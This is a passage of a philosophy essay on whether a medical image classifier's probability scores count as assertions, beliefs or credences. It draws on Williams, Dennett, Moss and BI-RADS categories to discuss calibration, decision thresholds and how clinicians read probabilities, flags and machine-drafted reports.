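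Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats chatbots and calculators alike, when chatbots seem closer to real speakers. This objection has little force for a classifier, which is much more like a calculator. A more serious difficulty is that the doctor may not be pretending at all. Mallory wants his theory to fit how people actually use these systems, and he supports it by arguing that if users weren't pretending, they would be suffering from a mass delusion. Pretence and delusion may be the main options with a chatbot. But a doctor can read 0.85 as she reads a white blood cell count, as a measurement that bears on the diagnosis, without imagining that anyone has spoken to her. She may prefer to imagine a colleague when the display labels the program a "second reader", but she can use the number without doing so.

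His reason for calling machine text meaningless is also weaker here. A chatbot generates its own sentences, and nobody chooses the words of a particular answer in advance, but the classifier generates only the number. Before the man came to the hospital, a designer had chosen the word "pneumonia" and decided that the score should appear next to it.

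## Whether a classifier believes anything

A radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray can report it, keep quiet, or falsely tell the patient that the X-ray is clear. Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self* (1973), argued that nothing has beliefs in the full sense unless it has this choice. He imagined a machine that gathers information through sensors, draws conclusions and prints them, and can even mark some sentences as claims and others as hypotheses. But its inner state directly determines what it prints. If it prints anything else, it has malfunctioned, because it can't try to mislead anyone. Williams called its inner states "B-states" rather than beliefs, and put its "assertions" in scare quotes because he thought asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes.

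The classifier is simpler than Williams's machine. It uses a fixed formula to turn its raw value for the man, 1.73, into 0.85, and it has no step that could withhold the number or mark it as a hypothesis.

Williams was more generous about knowledge. In his example, a woman having an affair tells her lover "He knows". The lover asks whether the other man has good reasons for thinking so, and she replies that he probably just heard the gossip next door. Williams thought it would be absurd for the lover to conclude that the man doesn't know, because she means that he has found out through a chain of information that starts somewhere near the facts. In this sense Williams's machine can know when a plane leaves. A correct pneumothorax flag might also count as knowledge if it depends on the air around the lung. A flag that depends on a chest drain has a weaker claim, since the drain may still be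 there after the air has gone.

Asserting something can't require believing it, because people can lie. Williams and Bayne find a weaker condition plausible, that an asserter must at least be capable of believing or disbelieving what it says. Liars meet this condition, but groups may not. A hospital can announce that its scanners are safe while every member of its board privately doubts it, and patients can hold the hospital to the announcement. Either the hospital has beliefs that none of its members share, or it can make assertions without being able to believe anything.

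Almotahari adds that a defender of machine assertion could give up the word "assertion" and speak of "quasi-assertion" instead. If people get knowledge from quasi-assertions in the same way, the argument from belief only changes the terminology. So a lack of belief wouldn't settle whether the man's 0.85 is an assertion, though it would still be a reason not to call the score the program's opinion.

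### What different theories of belief would count as evidence

Philosophers have no agreed theory of belief, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, and the main theories differ on what makes something a belief.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) defines a believer as anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works a little even for a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett objects to counting the lectern in his lecture room as a believer. Supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts only that it will stay put, which people already knew.

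Someone who treats the classifier this way supposes that it wants to report the truth and believes that the man has pneumonia, and so predicts a high score. Anyone who knows that engineers trained the network to match pneumonia labels would predict the same. When the two approaches lead to different predictions, knowing about the training is more useful. An engineer might well expect a network trained on images from two hospitals to raise its estimate because of a metal marker in the corner of the picture, which nobody would expect of a truth-seeking agent.

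Dennett argued that a mechanical explanation doesn't make beliefs unnecessary. Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something if they didn't see that many different movements all count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors. Similarly, two networks with quite different weights can give high scores to the same cases of pneumonia, and someone who followed only the arithmetic would miss what the networks have in common. But we can describe this pattern well enough by saying that both networks detect pneumonia, without mentioning belief.

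Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests when attributing beliefs helps explain behavior. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. In every case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A classifier, by contrast, does one thing with one kind of input, and one mechanism explains all of it.

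Other philosophers identify belief with a set of dispositions. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to act, to think and to have conscious experiences, and treats anything with only some of the usual set as a borderline case, as *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains. A radiologist who believes that the man has pneumonia will say so if asked, recommend treatment, infer that he has an infection, and feel surprised if a CT scan shows clear lungs. The classifier will return 0.85 if someone gives it the same pixels again, which is so small a part of the set that the classifier seems to fall short of even a borderline case.

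Stalnaker's version leaves out experience but ties belief to desire. On his view, a woman believes something if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it and her other beliefs were true. Williams made a similar point about a man who walks firmly onto a bridge. If the man wants to end up in the river, his walk doesn't show that he believes the bridge is safe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on such views even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs, because it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goal. The classifier has no goal once training is over, so its score can't show what it believes the way the man's walk can.

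Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes judgements that are active at a given moment from standing beliefs. A neural network would encode such judgements in its momentary activity and standing beliefs in its weights. The classifier's weights were fixed before the man arrived, so they can't encode a belief about him. At most, the network makes a judgement about him for a fraction of a second while it processes his image.

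Functionalists define belief by its role in reasoning and action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best example is a simulated town whose residents are programs built around a language model. Each program keeps a file of sentences about its observations and goals, and uses the file to plan its day. One program, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. The sentences in the file can be true or false, and they help cause what the program does next.

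Like a belief, a score can be true or false of a patient, but it causes nothing inside the classifier. The hospital's software may use the score to act, for example by moving every scan above 0.8 to the front of the queue. In that larger system the score does help produce an action, but a threshold that people chose takes the place of a desire.

States earlier in the network might function more like beliefs. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers built a second program, called a probe, that could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity to encode a white piece in place of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. To run the same experiment on a chest classifier, researchers would look for an internal pattern that tracks fluid around the lung, change it, and check whether the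 scores for several diseases shift in a medically sensible way.

Fred Dretske's account of belief gives the strongest case that classifiers have beliefs. For Dretske, a belief is an internal state that has the function of indicating something, so it can misfire, and learning has given it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. An engineer installs the metal strip in a thermostat, whereas a neural network's features develop in training, which strengthens the ones that go with the pneumonia label. This is at least a little like learning, and a high score for a healthy man is a misfire. The case is again weaker on control of behaviour, because the network's features only produce a number, while an animal's beliefs guide it to food or away from danger. A classifier therefore does much better on the information its states carry than on how it uses them. According to Chalmers, theorists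 increasingly look at both. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, likewise examines both a language model's representations and its dispositions to act.

### Whether 0.85 is a credence

The score may be a credence, or degree of belief, even if the classifier has no yes-or-no beliefs. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish two views of credence. Mentalists think a credence is a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, causes her to act. Behaviourists think it is a number that an observer works out from her choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models mean a real mental state. They think it is plausible that language models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive.

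One way to discover a person's credence is to pay her for forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a scheme in which someone who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the thing is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Suppose a radiologist is 85% sure of pneumonia. If she announces 0.85, she can expect:

0.85 × 0.9775 + 0.15 × 0.2775 = 0.8725 dollars

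If she announces 0.70 or 1 instead, she can expect only 0.85 dollars, so it pays her to say what she thinks.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money. Payment gives the radiologist a reason to reveal an opinion she had before anyone offered to pay her. Log loss, the training penalty, also rewards honest forecasts over exaggerated ones, but training changes the weights until they produce numbers with a low penalty rather than drawing out an opinion the network already had.

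Keeling and Street also doubt that anyone can infer a language model's credences, if it has any, from its output probabilities. If someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, it spreads its probability over possible next words. "Yes" gets some of it, but so do "sure", "absolutely", "probably" and even "triangle". No obvious rule combines 70% for "yes" and 12% for "probably" into one degree of belief, and rewording the question changes the numbers. A classifier avoids these problems because it has a single output for pneumonia and takes an image instead of a question.

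Another of their doubts does apply to classifiers. Users of a language model can set its temperature, the same constant T that developers use to recalibrate a classifier, so the probabilities partly reflect the user's choice. Keeling and Street suggest that the value used in training, usually 1, may be the only non-arbitrary one. By that reasoning, the classifier's credence about the man would be 0.85, not the 0.70 it gives when T is 2. But developers would choose 2 because it brings the scores closer to how often patients have the disease, so the classifier's own credence could be less accurate than the corrected score.

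### Four tests for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests of whether an internal state of a language model is like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can satisfy each test to a greater or lesser degree. The tests need some adapting for a classifier, which has only a short list of outputs.

To meet the accuracy standard, the state has to be right reasonably often about things the system should be able to get right. Many classifiers meet this standard on images from the hospital that supplied their training data. But accuracy can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that seemed to read from a language model's internal activity whether a sentence was true, with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes were responding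 to something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, much as chest drains correlate with pneumothorax.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading a system's state works across different subjects. A classifier meets this condition too easily, because the same sigmoid produces every score and the classifier can't be tested on subjects outside its list of labels.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the model's output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone asks a language model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. Altering the grids of numbers just before a classifier's last layer changes its scores,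 so the classifier uses those grids, but it doesn't use the scores for anything. Language models may be different. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that their confidence affects what they do.

Coherence is the most revealing test for a classifier with separate sigmoids. Suppose one gives a woman 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.45 for lung opacity, meaning any area of lung that looks whiter than it should. Early pneumonia doesn't always show on an X-ray, but suppose that the list counts only pneumonia that does, so every case of pneumonia is also a case of lung opacity. The probability of an opacity then has to equal the probability of pneumonia plus the probability of an opacity with some other cause:

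0.45 = 0.60 + P(opacity without pneumonia)

The last term would have to be −0.15, but a probability cannot be negative. Anyone who held both numbers as credences would also accept bets that are certain to lose. They would consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the woman has pneumonia, and $0.45 a fair price for one that pays $1 if she has an opacity. If they bought the pneumonia ticket and sold the opacity ticket at those prices, they would lose at least $0.15 whatever her diagnosis.

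| What the woman has | Pneumonia ticket (bought) | Opacity ticket (sold) | Total, including the $0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, and so an opacity | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.15 |
| An opacity but no pneumonia | $0 | −$1 | −$1.15 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$0.15 |

Both scores could be ideal even though they can't both be rational degrees of belief about her lungs. Suppose the labels came from radiologists' reports, and the developers counted findings that weren't mentioned as negative. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" may not mention the opacity. Among 100 images like the woman's, 60 might then have the pneumonia label and only 45 the opacity label. The scores would match these label frequencies exactly, which is some reason to think they weren't degrees of belief about her lungs.

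Developers could have the software raise the opacity score to match the pneumonia score whenever the pneumonia score is higher. The two scores would then be consistent, but only because a programmer knew that pneumonia shows up as an opacity.

Herrmann and Levinstein also want the state to cover combinations of claims. The classifier gave the man 0.85 for pneumonia and 0.70 for fluid around the lung. By the rules of probability, his chance of having both is between 0.55 and 0.70, but the classifier has no figure for it. A radiologist might not have an exact figure either, but she could say whether she thought he had both.

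People often break the rules of probability, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Language models break them too. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that these models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's confidence across logically related questions fits any coherent set of credences. Whether a conflict leads to a correction seems more telling than the conflict itself. A radiologist who realises that she has rated pneumonia as more likely than an opacity will change one of her estimates, while the classifier will keep returning the same two scores for the same image.

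### A patient without a fever

Suppose a radiologist and an image-only classifier both give a patient a 0.85 probability of pneumonia from the same X-ray. The radiologist then learns that he has no fever. Suppose, hypothetically, that among patients with images like his, 30% of those with pneumonia have no fever, compared with 80% of those without pneumonia. Multiplying her original odds of 5.67 by 0.30/0.80 gives 2.13, so her probability should fall to 0.68. She is unlikely to calculate this, but she will probably become less sure. The classifier's score stays at 0.85 because it has no input for the patient's temperature.

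The classifier hasn't made an error, since 0.85 may still be the right probability given the image alone. Its failure to revise doesn't by itself prove that it has no beliefs. The usual rule for revising beliefs is that someone who learns a fact should adopt the probabilities she previously assigned on the assumption that it was true. Herrmann and Levinstein note that philosophers agree less about such rules than about coherence at a single moment, and leave the rules out of their tests.

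It is hard to see a state as even a narrow belief if no other conclusion the system reaches can count against it. The classifier's pneumonia score is such a state, since it doesn't respond even to the classifier's opacity score for the same image. By contrast, a radiologist who reads X-rays for a hospital abroad and never sees the patients' notes still believes what she reports, and she would take the notes into account if someone sent them.

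Some philosophers use a less demanding notion of belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs to language models gives some reason to accept that the models have beliefs, provided that belief doesn't require anything as demanding as consciousness. Chalmers speaks of "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat can have when it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he attributes "quasi-beliefs" to chatbots. A classifier could have a generalized attitude about a patient's lungs. These terms can describe how a program works without first settling whether it has a mind. But a doctor who is told that the classifier has such an attitude can't infer that it would respond to anything she knows about the patient.

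Models that read both images and text can respond to some information about the patient that isn't in the image. A simple thermostat's mechanism could also control the water level in a tank, so its states are hardly about heat. Dennett imagined giving the thermostat an eye that could see people shivering, an ear so that they could tell it how cold they were, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything else and its internal states serve more functions. On this view, a model that lowers its probability for pneumonia when it receives the words "no fever" is closer to having a belief about the patient than an image-only classifier is.

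How much closer depends on the model. If developers add a box for the patient's temperature to an ordinary classifier, it has one more input, but its scores still don't affect one another. Researchers can run harder tests on a model that accepts any sentence. In three separate runs, they could tell it that the patient has no fever, that his temperature is 36.8 °C, and that he came to the hospital by bus. The two statements about temperature should lower the figure for pneumonia by about the same amount, and the bus should make no difference. Language models may well fail this test. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that they were confident and accurate when given correct evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and became less confident when given irrelevant evidence. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the question of whether AI systems have beliefs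 as largely empirical, and experiments like these could help answer it.

A combined model might partly meet Williams's condition. A user could instruct it to report an X-ray as normal when the image plainly shows pneumonia. If a probe found that an internal state still marked pneumonia as present, and that state helped determine what the model left out, there would be a gap between what the model represented and what it wrote. Neither Williams's machine nor the man's classifier has such a gap. However, the user would still be the one who decided to mislead.

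## Probabilities, flags and flat statements

A hospital can connect the same network to different displays. For the man with the cough, one might show "pneumonia 0.85", another "HIGH", a third "refer to chest clinic", and a fourth a drafted sentence for his report: "There is pneumonia in the right lower lobe." The network does the same calculation each time. If his lungs turn out to be clear, the sentence was wrong, but "refer" may still have been good advice, and it isn't obvious whether the number was wrong. "HIGH" is the vaguest of the four, because it could mean that his chance of pneumonia is high, or only that it is higher than most patients'.

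### Three ways to read "0.85"

An output of 0.85 could be a claim about a chance, namely that 85% of the patients in some group who have images like this one have pneumonia. That claim is either true or false, but one patient with clear lungs can't refute it. A second program's output of 0.60 contradicts it only if both figures concern the same group and the same evidence. A radiologist who lowers her own figure from 0.85 to 0.68 on learning that a patient has no fever isn't contradicting an image-only classifier, because her figure is a chance given both the image and the temperature.

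The number could instead express confidence. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, defends a view of this kind for "might" and sketches how to extend it to "probably". He starts from sentences that sound contradictory, such as "Suppose he doesn't have pneumonia and he probably does." If "probably" described a chance, this would be easy to suppose, since healthy men sometimes have X-rays of a kind that usually goes with pneumonia. Yalcin concludes that "probably" places a condition on a body of information, not on the world. The information must give the claim a probability above one half. Someone who tells a colleague "he probably has pneumonia" is proposing that they both work from information that meets this condition. The colleague can accept or refuse the proposal, but on this view no separate fact would make it true.

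Yalcin supports the view with a story in which there is no lead on Pluto, but nobody has any evidence either way. Many people are inclined to say it is not true that there might be lead on Pluto. They seem to judge the sentence by what they have just been told rather than by what anyone in the story knows. Similarly, someone who has just learned that the man's lungs are clear will resist "he probably has pneumonia", however good his doctor's reasons were for saying it.

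But "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" sounds like the result of research. Yalcin suggests that people who talk this way are trying to keep their assumptions in line with what the relevant experts know. Hospital staff may likewise treat a number on a screen as what the program's tests support. In practice, this would bring the second reading close to the first.

Yalcin also requires that the information recognise an alternative before it can make that alternative probable or improbable. If a classifier's list has no entry for tumours, its scores assign a tumour no probability, not even a low one. A doctor looking at a high score for pneumonia could easily forget this.

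The philosopher Sarah Moss goes further and holds that people can believe, assert and even know "probabilistic contents". As Easwaran (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains in his review of her book of that name, such a content is a set of possible assignments of probabilities. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical reading of the book, gives the form. For the man's score it would be:

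{μ : μ(pneumonia) = 0.85}

The content of a 0.85 output for pneumonia is the set of all probability assignments μ that give pneumonia exactly 0.85. A person believes this content if her own probabilities are in the set. A doctor who is 80% sure that a patient has pneumonia doesn't believe it, but she does believe that the patient probably has pneumonia, because the content of that claim is the larger set of assignments that give pneumonia a probability above one half.

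Easwaran thinks the biggest worry about Moss's view concerns truth. People can know only what is true, and a restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so it is unclear how it can be true that it is probably to the left. Moss points out that people do call such claims true or false. They say it is true that at least one degree of global warming is likely over the next hundred years, and false that ten degrees or more is likely, even though the actual rise will be one exact figure. Her answer relies on a form of expressivism in which, roughly, someone who calls a "probably" claim true is agreeing with it, not comparing it with a further fact.

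Someone who expresses confidence in a claim is talking about the claim's subject, not reporting on their own mind. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) mentions an objection by Maher to theories that treat such statements as self-reports. If Amy is 50% confident that her package has arrived, she is thinking about the package, not her own state of mind. A doctor who says "85%" is likewise talking about the patient.

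The last reading makes "pneumonia 0.85" a hedged claim of disease, like "I think it's pneumonia." The speaker puts forward the simple claim that the patient has pneumonia, and the number marks how firmly. Moss rejects this division into a simple content and an attached degree of belief. The reading also fits poorly with a scale that runs down to zero. A score of 0.23 can hardly be a weak claim that the patient has pneumonia, so at some lower score the claim has to turn into a denial. That presumably happens at 0.5, where there would be no claim at all. Hedging fits displays with two or three words, such as "positive" and "doubtful", much better.

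| Reading of "0.85" | He turns out not to have pneumonia | A second program returns 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| A chance has this value | It may still be true | A conflict only if the group and the evidence are the same |
| An expression of confidence | Nobody should accept it any longer, though it may have been reasonable | A conflict, since nobody can adopt both figures |
| A hedged claim of disease | It was false | Both claim that he has pneumonia |

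The first reading suits a classifier best, because developers fit and test its scores against frequencies. The second reading requires someone who holds the confidence that the number expresses, and a program that never revises one score in light of another is a poor candidate. But a doctor who repeats the number to a colleague can mean it in the second way, and the colleague would not hear a difference.

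### From "85%" to "it is pneumonia"

In Babushkina and Votsis's example, a doctor goes from "85% pneumonia" to "most likely pneumonia" to "it is pneumonia", and then prescribes. If she knows how the scores relate to her own patients, she can correct the first step, but "most likely" is still ambiguous. It can mean the most probable item on a list or more probable than not. If a patient's chances are 40% for pneumonia, 35% for a tumour and 25% for tuberculosis, pneumonia is the most likely of the three, but he probably doesn't have it.

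The second step conflicts with Williamson's lottery argument, which holds that the odds alone don't justify saying "your ticket did not win". Suppose there are 1,000 tickets and one winner. The chance that a given ticket lost is 99.9%, which is higher than the certainty of most diagnoses. If that were enough to justify saying "this ticket lost", it would justify saying so of all 1,000 tickets, even to someone who knows that one of them won. Raising the required probability doesn't help, because a large enough lottery would meet any standard short of certainty. A doctor who declares pneumonia in each of 100 patients, based on a well-calibrated probability of 0.85, is in the same position, except that about 15 of her statements are false.

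However, people make flat statements on less reliable evidence than lottery odds. Someone who reads a football result in the newspaper can say who won, even if the paper misprints one result in 500. One common explanation is that the printed result depends on what happened in the match, whereas the odds on a ticket are the same whether it won or lost.

The man's score is partly like the newspaper and partly like the ticket. It was computed from an image of his own chest, and clear lungs would normally have produced a lower score, so to that extent it is like the newspaper, though much less accurate. But if the network raised the score because of a metal marker from a hospital where pneumonia is common, that part of the score would have been the same with clear lungs, and it is like the ticket. The 0.85 alone doesn't show how much of the score depended on the condition of his lungs.

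Moss discusses cases where this difference seems to have a moral side, and Easwaran gives two of them. People are fairly willing to say they know a bird is yellow if 90% of the birds that make its sound are yellow, but they are unwilling to say they know a particular spectator at a rodeo stole his seat if 90% of the people there did. Moss explains this by saying that legal or moral norms require people to keep in mind that an individual may differ from his group. A doctor plausibly has such a duty to her patient, and it would count against saying "it is pneumonia" when the main evidence is how common pneumonia is on his ward.

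Doctors do say "it's pneumonia" with some doubt left, and it would be pedantic to object every time. Moss accounts for this too. On her view, strictly speaking, nobody knows that Paris is the largest city in Europe unless they have ruled out every possibility that London is larger. But people speak loosely, as they do when a recipe calls for "exactly 234°F", and what they say is close enough for the purpose. "It's pneumonia" may be close enough for a doctor choosing an antibiotic tonight, but not for a colleague deciding whether the man needs another X-ray in six weeks, in case there is a tumour behind the infection. This matters because the sentence stays in his file after the antibiotic has been chosen.

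A doctor can prescribe antibiotics without first stating flatly that the patient has pneumonia. "Probably pneumonia" is enough if the harm of leaving pneumonia untreated outweighs the harm of an unnecessary course.

### Where to set a flag

The same reasoning fixes the threshold for a flag. Let p be the chance that a woman has breast cancer, C_FP the cost of recalling a healthy woman (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a cancer (a false negative). Assume that correct results cost nothing extra. Flagging her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging her has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

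(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing gives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, a clinic should flag any woman whose chance of cancer is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Among 100 women who each have a 5% chance, about five will have cancer. Missing those five would be as bad as 100 needless recalls, while recalling everyone would cause only about 95. So the clinic should flag all 100, although about 95 of them are healthy. This works only if the classifier's output is a sound probability. If the program only ranks women, the clinic would first have to count the cancers at each score.

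If such a flag were a claim that the woman has cancer, it would be false for 95 of these 100 women, yet the clinic would be right to keep making it. That policy would be strange for a claim but is sensible for a recommendation. Suppose another clinic thinks a missed cancer is only four times as bad as a needless recall, so its threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A woman with a 10% chance of cancer is flagged at the first clinic but not at the second, even if the staff at both clinics agree on every fact about her and disagree only about what to do.

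One could still read the flag as a claim that her chance of cancer is above 4.8%. That claim can be true even if she does not have cancer, but the flag is of little use to her or her doctor unless they know the threshold.

A flag marked "recall" is easy to take as a recommendation, while the same output marked "cancer" looks like a diagnosis. A nurse who tells the woman that the computer found cancer will usually be misleading her. Researchers count every healthy woman with a flag as a false positive, but that only compares the flag with the disease and doesn't show that anyone claimed she was ill. Where a system flags "pneumothorax" at scores of 0.5 or more, the flag is much closer to a diagnosis, so it seems natural to call it false when the patient's lung has re-expanded.

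### Radiologists who report probabilities

Radiologists themselves assert probabilities, most systematically in breast imaging. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), part of the current edition of its BI-RADS reporting system, links each result category to a range of probabilities and a course of action.

| Category | Likelihood of cancer | What should follow |
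|---|---|---|
| 1, negative, and 2, benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3, probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Usually a check after six months |
| 4A, low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B, moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C, high suspicion | 50% to under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5, highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |

The cost formula would give a biopsy threshold of 2% if missing a cancer were 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The comparison is rough, because a woman in category 3 is asked to return for another check, where a missed cancer would often be found.

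A radiologist who chooses 4A therefore both makes a claim about the chance of cancer and recommends a biopsy. If the biopsy shows no cancer, her report wasn't false, since the category implies that at least 90 in 100 such biopsies will show none. This fits the first reading of a probability and rules out the third. Her categories can also be tested the same way as a classifier's scores. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) collects results from studies of breast MRI, for which the current edition has introduced the subdivisions of category 4. Cancer rates ranged from 2.5 to 14.2% in 4A, 21.4 to 41.2% in 4B and 77.2 to 83.3% in 4C. Only the upper end of 4A falls outside the official ranges.

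The words are far less exact than the numbers. "Suspicious" covers any chance of cancer from just over 2% to just under 95%. According to the American College of Radiology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in 2024 for the previous edition, US rules require a mammography report to include the words of the category but not its number. A woman who reads "suspicious" needs a biopsy whether her chance of cancer is 3% or 90%, so the word works as a recommendation even though it gives her little information about her risk.

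Evidence can move a finding from one category to another without any change in the patient. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) notes in its list of changes that the previous edition treated a single widened milk duct as suspicious unless there was a benign explanation. Such a duct can now count as benign if the woman has no symptoms and the images show nothing else suspicious, though one that appears on a first examination may still need more imaging. Minichetti and colleagues describe this as a move from category 4A, where the chance of cancer is above 2%, to category 2, where it is practically zero.

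The system also has a category for incomplete assessments, Category 0, which the radiologist uses when she needs more images or earlier ones for comparison. She shouldn't use it for a finding that is already suspicious, since that would only delay the biopsy.

### What people do with different displays

Experiments suggest that the form of an output affects decisions even when the underlying information is the same. In 2022 Adam and colleagues reported an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. The researchers built an algorithm biased against Black and Muslim men. When it recommended calling the police, participants tended to follow it, and their decisions became biased too. When it only flagged a risk of violence, they decided much as they did without it. The participants were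 judging summaries of emergency calls, not scans, but the difference between the recommendation and the flag is almost exactly the one between "refer" and "HIGH".

More detail can help readers if it answers their question. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) gave readers different kinds of AI support for diagnosing pictures of skin lesions. A probability for each possible diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant didn't raise it, presumably because the task was to name the lesion and several diagnoses can fit the same probability of malignancy.

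Categories can also mislead experts. In a study published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the correct category for 82% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, and for 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The study did not test whether showing a probability instead of a category would have misled them less.

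### Sentences the image cannot support

Some models draft a written report instead of giving a probability. They learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so they produce the sentences that usually accompany such an image. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, and Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar showed in 2022 that models trained on these reports also refer to earlier examinations, even when they have received only a single image. If this is the man's first X-ray and the model writes that his lungs are "unchanged since the previous examination", nothing in the image could support that statement, whatever the state of his lungs. A classifier can't make this mistake, because none of its categories refers to an earlier examination.

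In a large 2025 comparison by Tanno and colleagues, radiologists looked for errors in reports written by a model and by other radiologists. Among X-rays from ordinary inpatients and outpatients, the model's report had clinically significant errors in 47.6% of cases and the human's in 38.8%, including 24.8% in which both did. The human error rate matters as well as the gap, because human reports are the usual standard for judging a model's. A model's drafts can still be useful to someone who checks them. In another 2025 study, covering almost 24,000 X-rays, Huang and colleagues found that radiologists who started from a drafted report finished about 15% faster, and reviewers found no loss of accuracy.

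A drafted sentence also doesn't show how close the decision was. A model may write "there is pneumonia" both when those words were only slightly more likely than the alternatives and when nothing else was likely. It may also write "possible pneumonia", but it learned that phrase from radiologists who use it for different degrees of doubt, and sometimes out of caution. Unless someone checks how often patients with "possible pneumonia" in their drafts turn out to have it, the phrase is less informative to the doctor than a probability of 0.85 that has been checked against patient outcomes.

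### Flat statements only with a certificate

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that in high-stakes matters, including health, a machine may assert or deny something only if it can produce a certificate that an auditor can check and the people affected can challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert that a mathematical object exists without a way to construct it, or assert "either this or not this" without a proof of one side.

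In Jülich's own example, a chatbot has to decide whether a minister's conduct counts as serious corruption. One condition is that he received a benefit worth at least $500,000. Incomplete records put its value between $300,000 and $800,000, so the chatbot may neither assert nor deny that the condition holds. New documents narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000, which shows that this condition is met, but the chatbot still needs separate grounds for the others.

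A similar test can apply to a network's score. Suppose a hospital flags pneumonia at 0.80, the man scores 0.85, and engineers can prove that the score would stay between 0.78 and 0.90 under small, specified changes to the image. The result is undetermined because part of that range is below the threshold. If they could prove a range of 0.82 to 0.88, the score would be certified as high enough. If a program picks one disease from several, the lowest possible score for that disease has to be above the highest possible score for every other disease.

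But this certifies something only about the network, not about the man's lungs. Jülich requires separate public grounds for any claim about the world. For pneumonia, these might be a CT scan or a radiologist's signed finding, and by then a flat statement from the program would add little. He also insists that failing to reach a threshold isn't a denial. The first clinic doesn't flag a woman whose chance of cancer is 4%, but it has no right to tell her that she is healthy.

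Jülich argues that a good track record isn't enough, because it usually belongs to a whole class of outputs and doesn't show what supports a particular one. The worry is similar to the one about lottery tickets. A doctor might reply that she relies on blood tests only because of their record. The proposal leaves some room for this, since a certificate can include evidence of calibration if the rules state in advance what may be inferred from it. "Of the patients tested here with this score, 85% had pneumonia" could presumably carry a certificate consisting of the test results. "Probably pneumonia" is more doubtful, because Jülich doesn't accept a hedge that people will treat as a verdict.

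Jülich also proves that any system that gives a certified yes or no in every case must contain a procedure that can settle every case. No such procedure exists for diagnosing pneumonia from a single chest X-ray, because early pneumonia doesn't always show. A designer who wants a yes or no for every patient must therefore give some answers without support, count "not shown" as "absent", or exclude the difficult patients. Jülich prefers to keep those patients and let the system answer "Undetermined", with a reason such as missing evidence or a range that is too wide.

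Abstaining also has drawbacks. Groups that are rare in the training data may get "Undetermined" more often and wait longer for treatment, so Jülich wants institutions to track how often each group gets that result. He also separates what a machine may state from what people should do in the meantime, which is important in an emergency department. A display could list the man's pneumonia as undetermined and still show an instruction to see him within the hour.

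## Whether makers, hospitals or clinicians speak through the device

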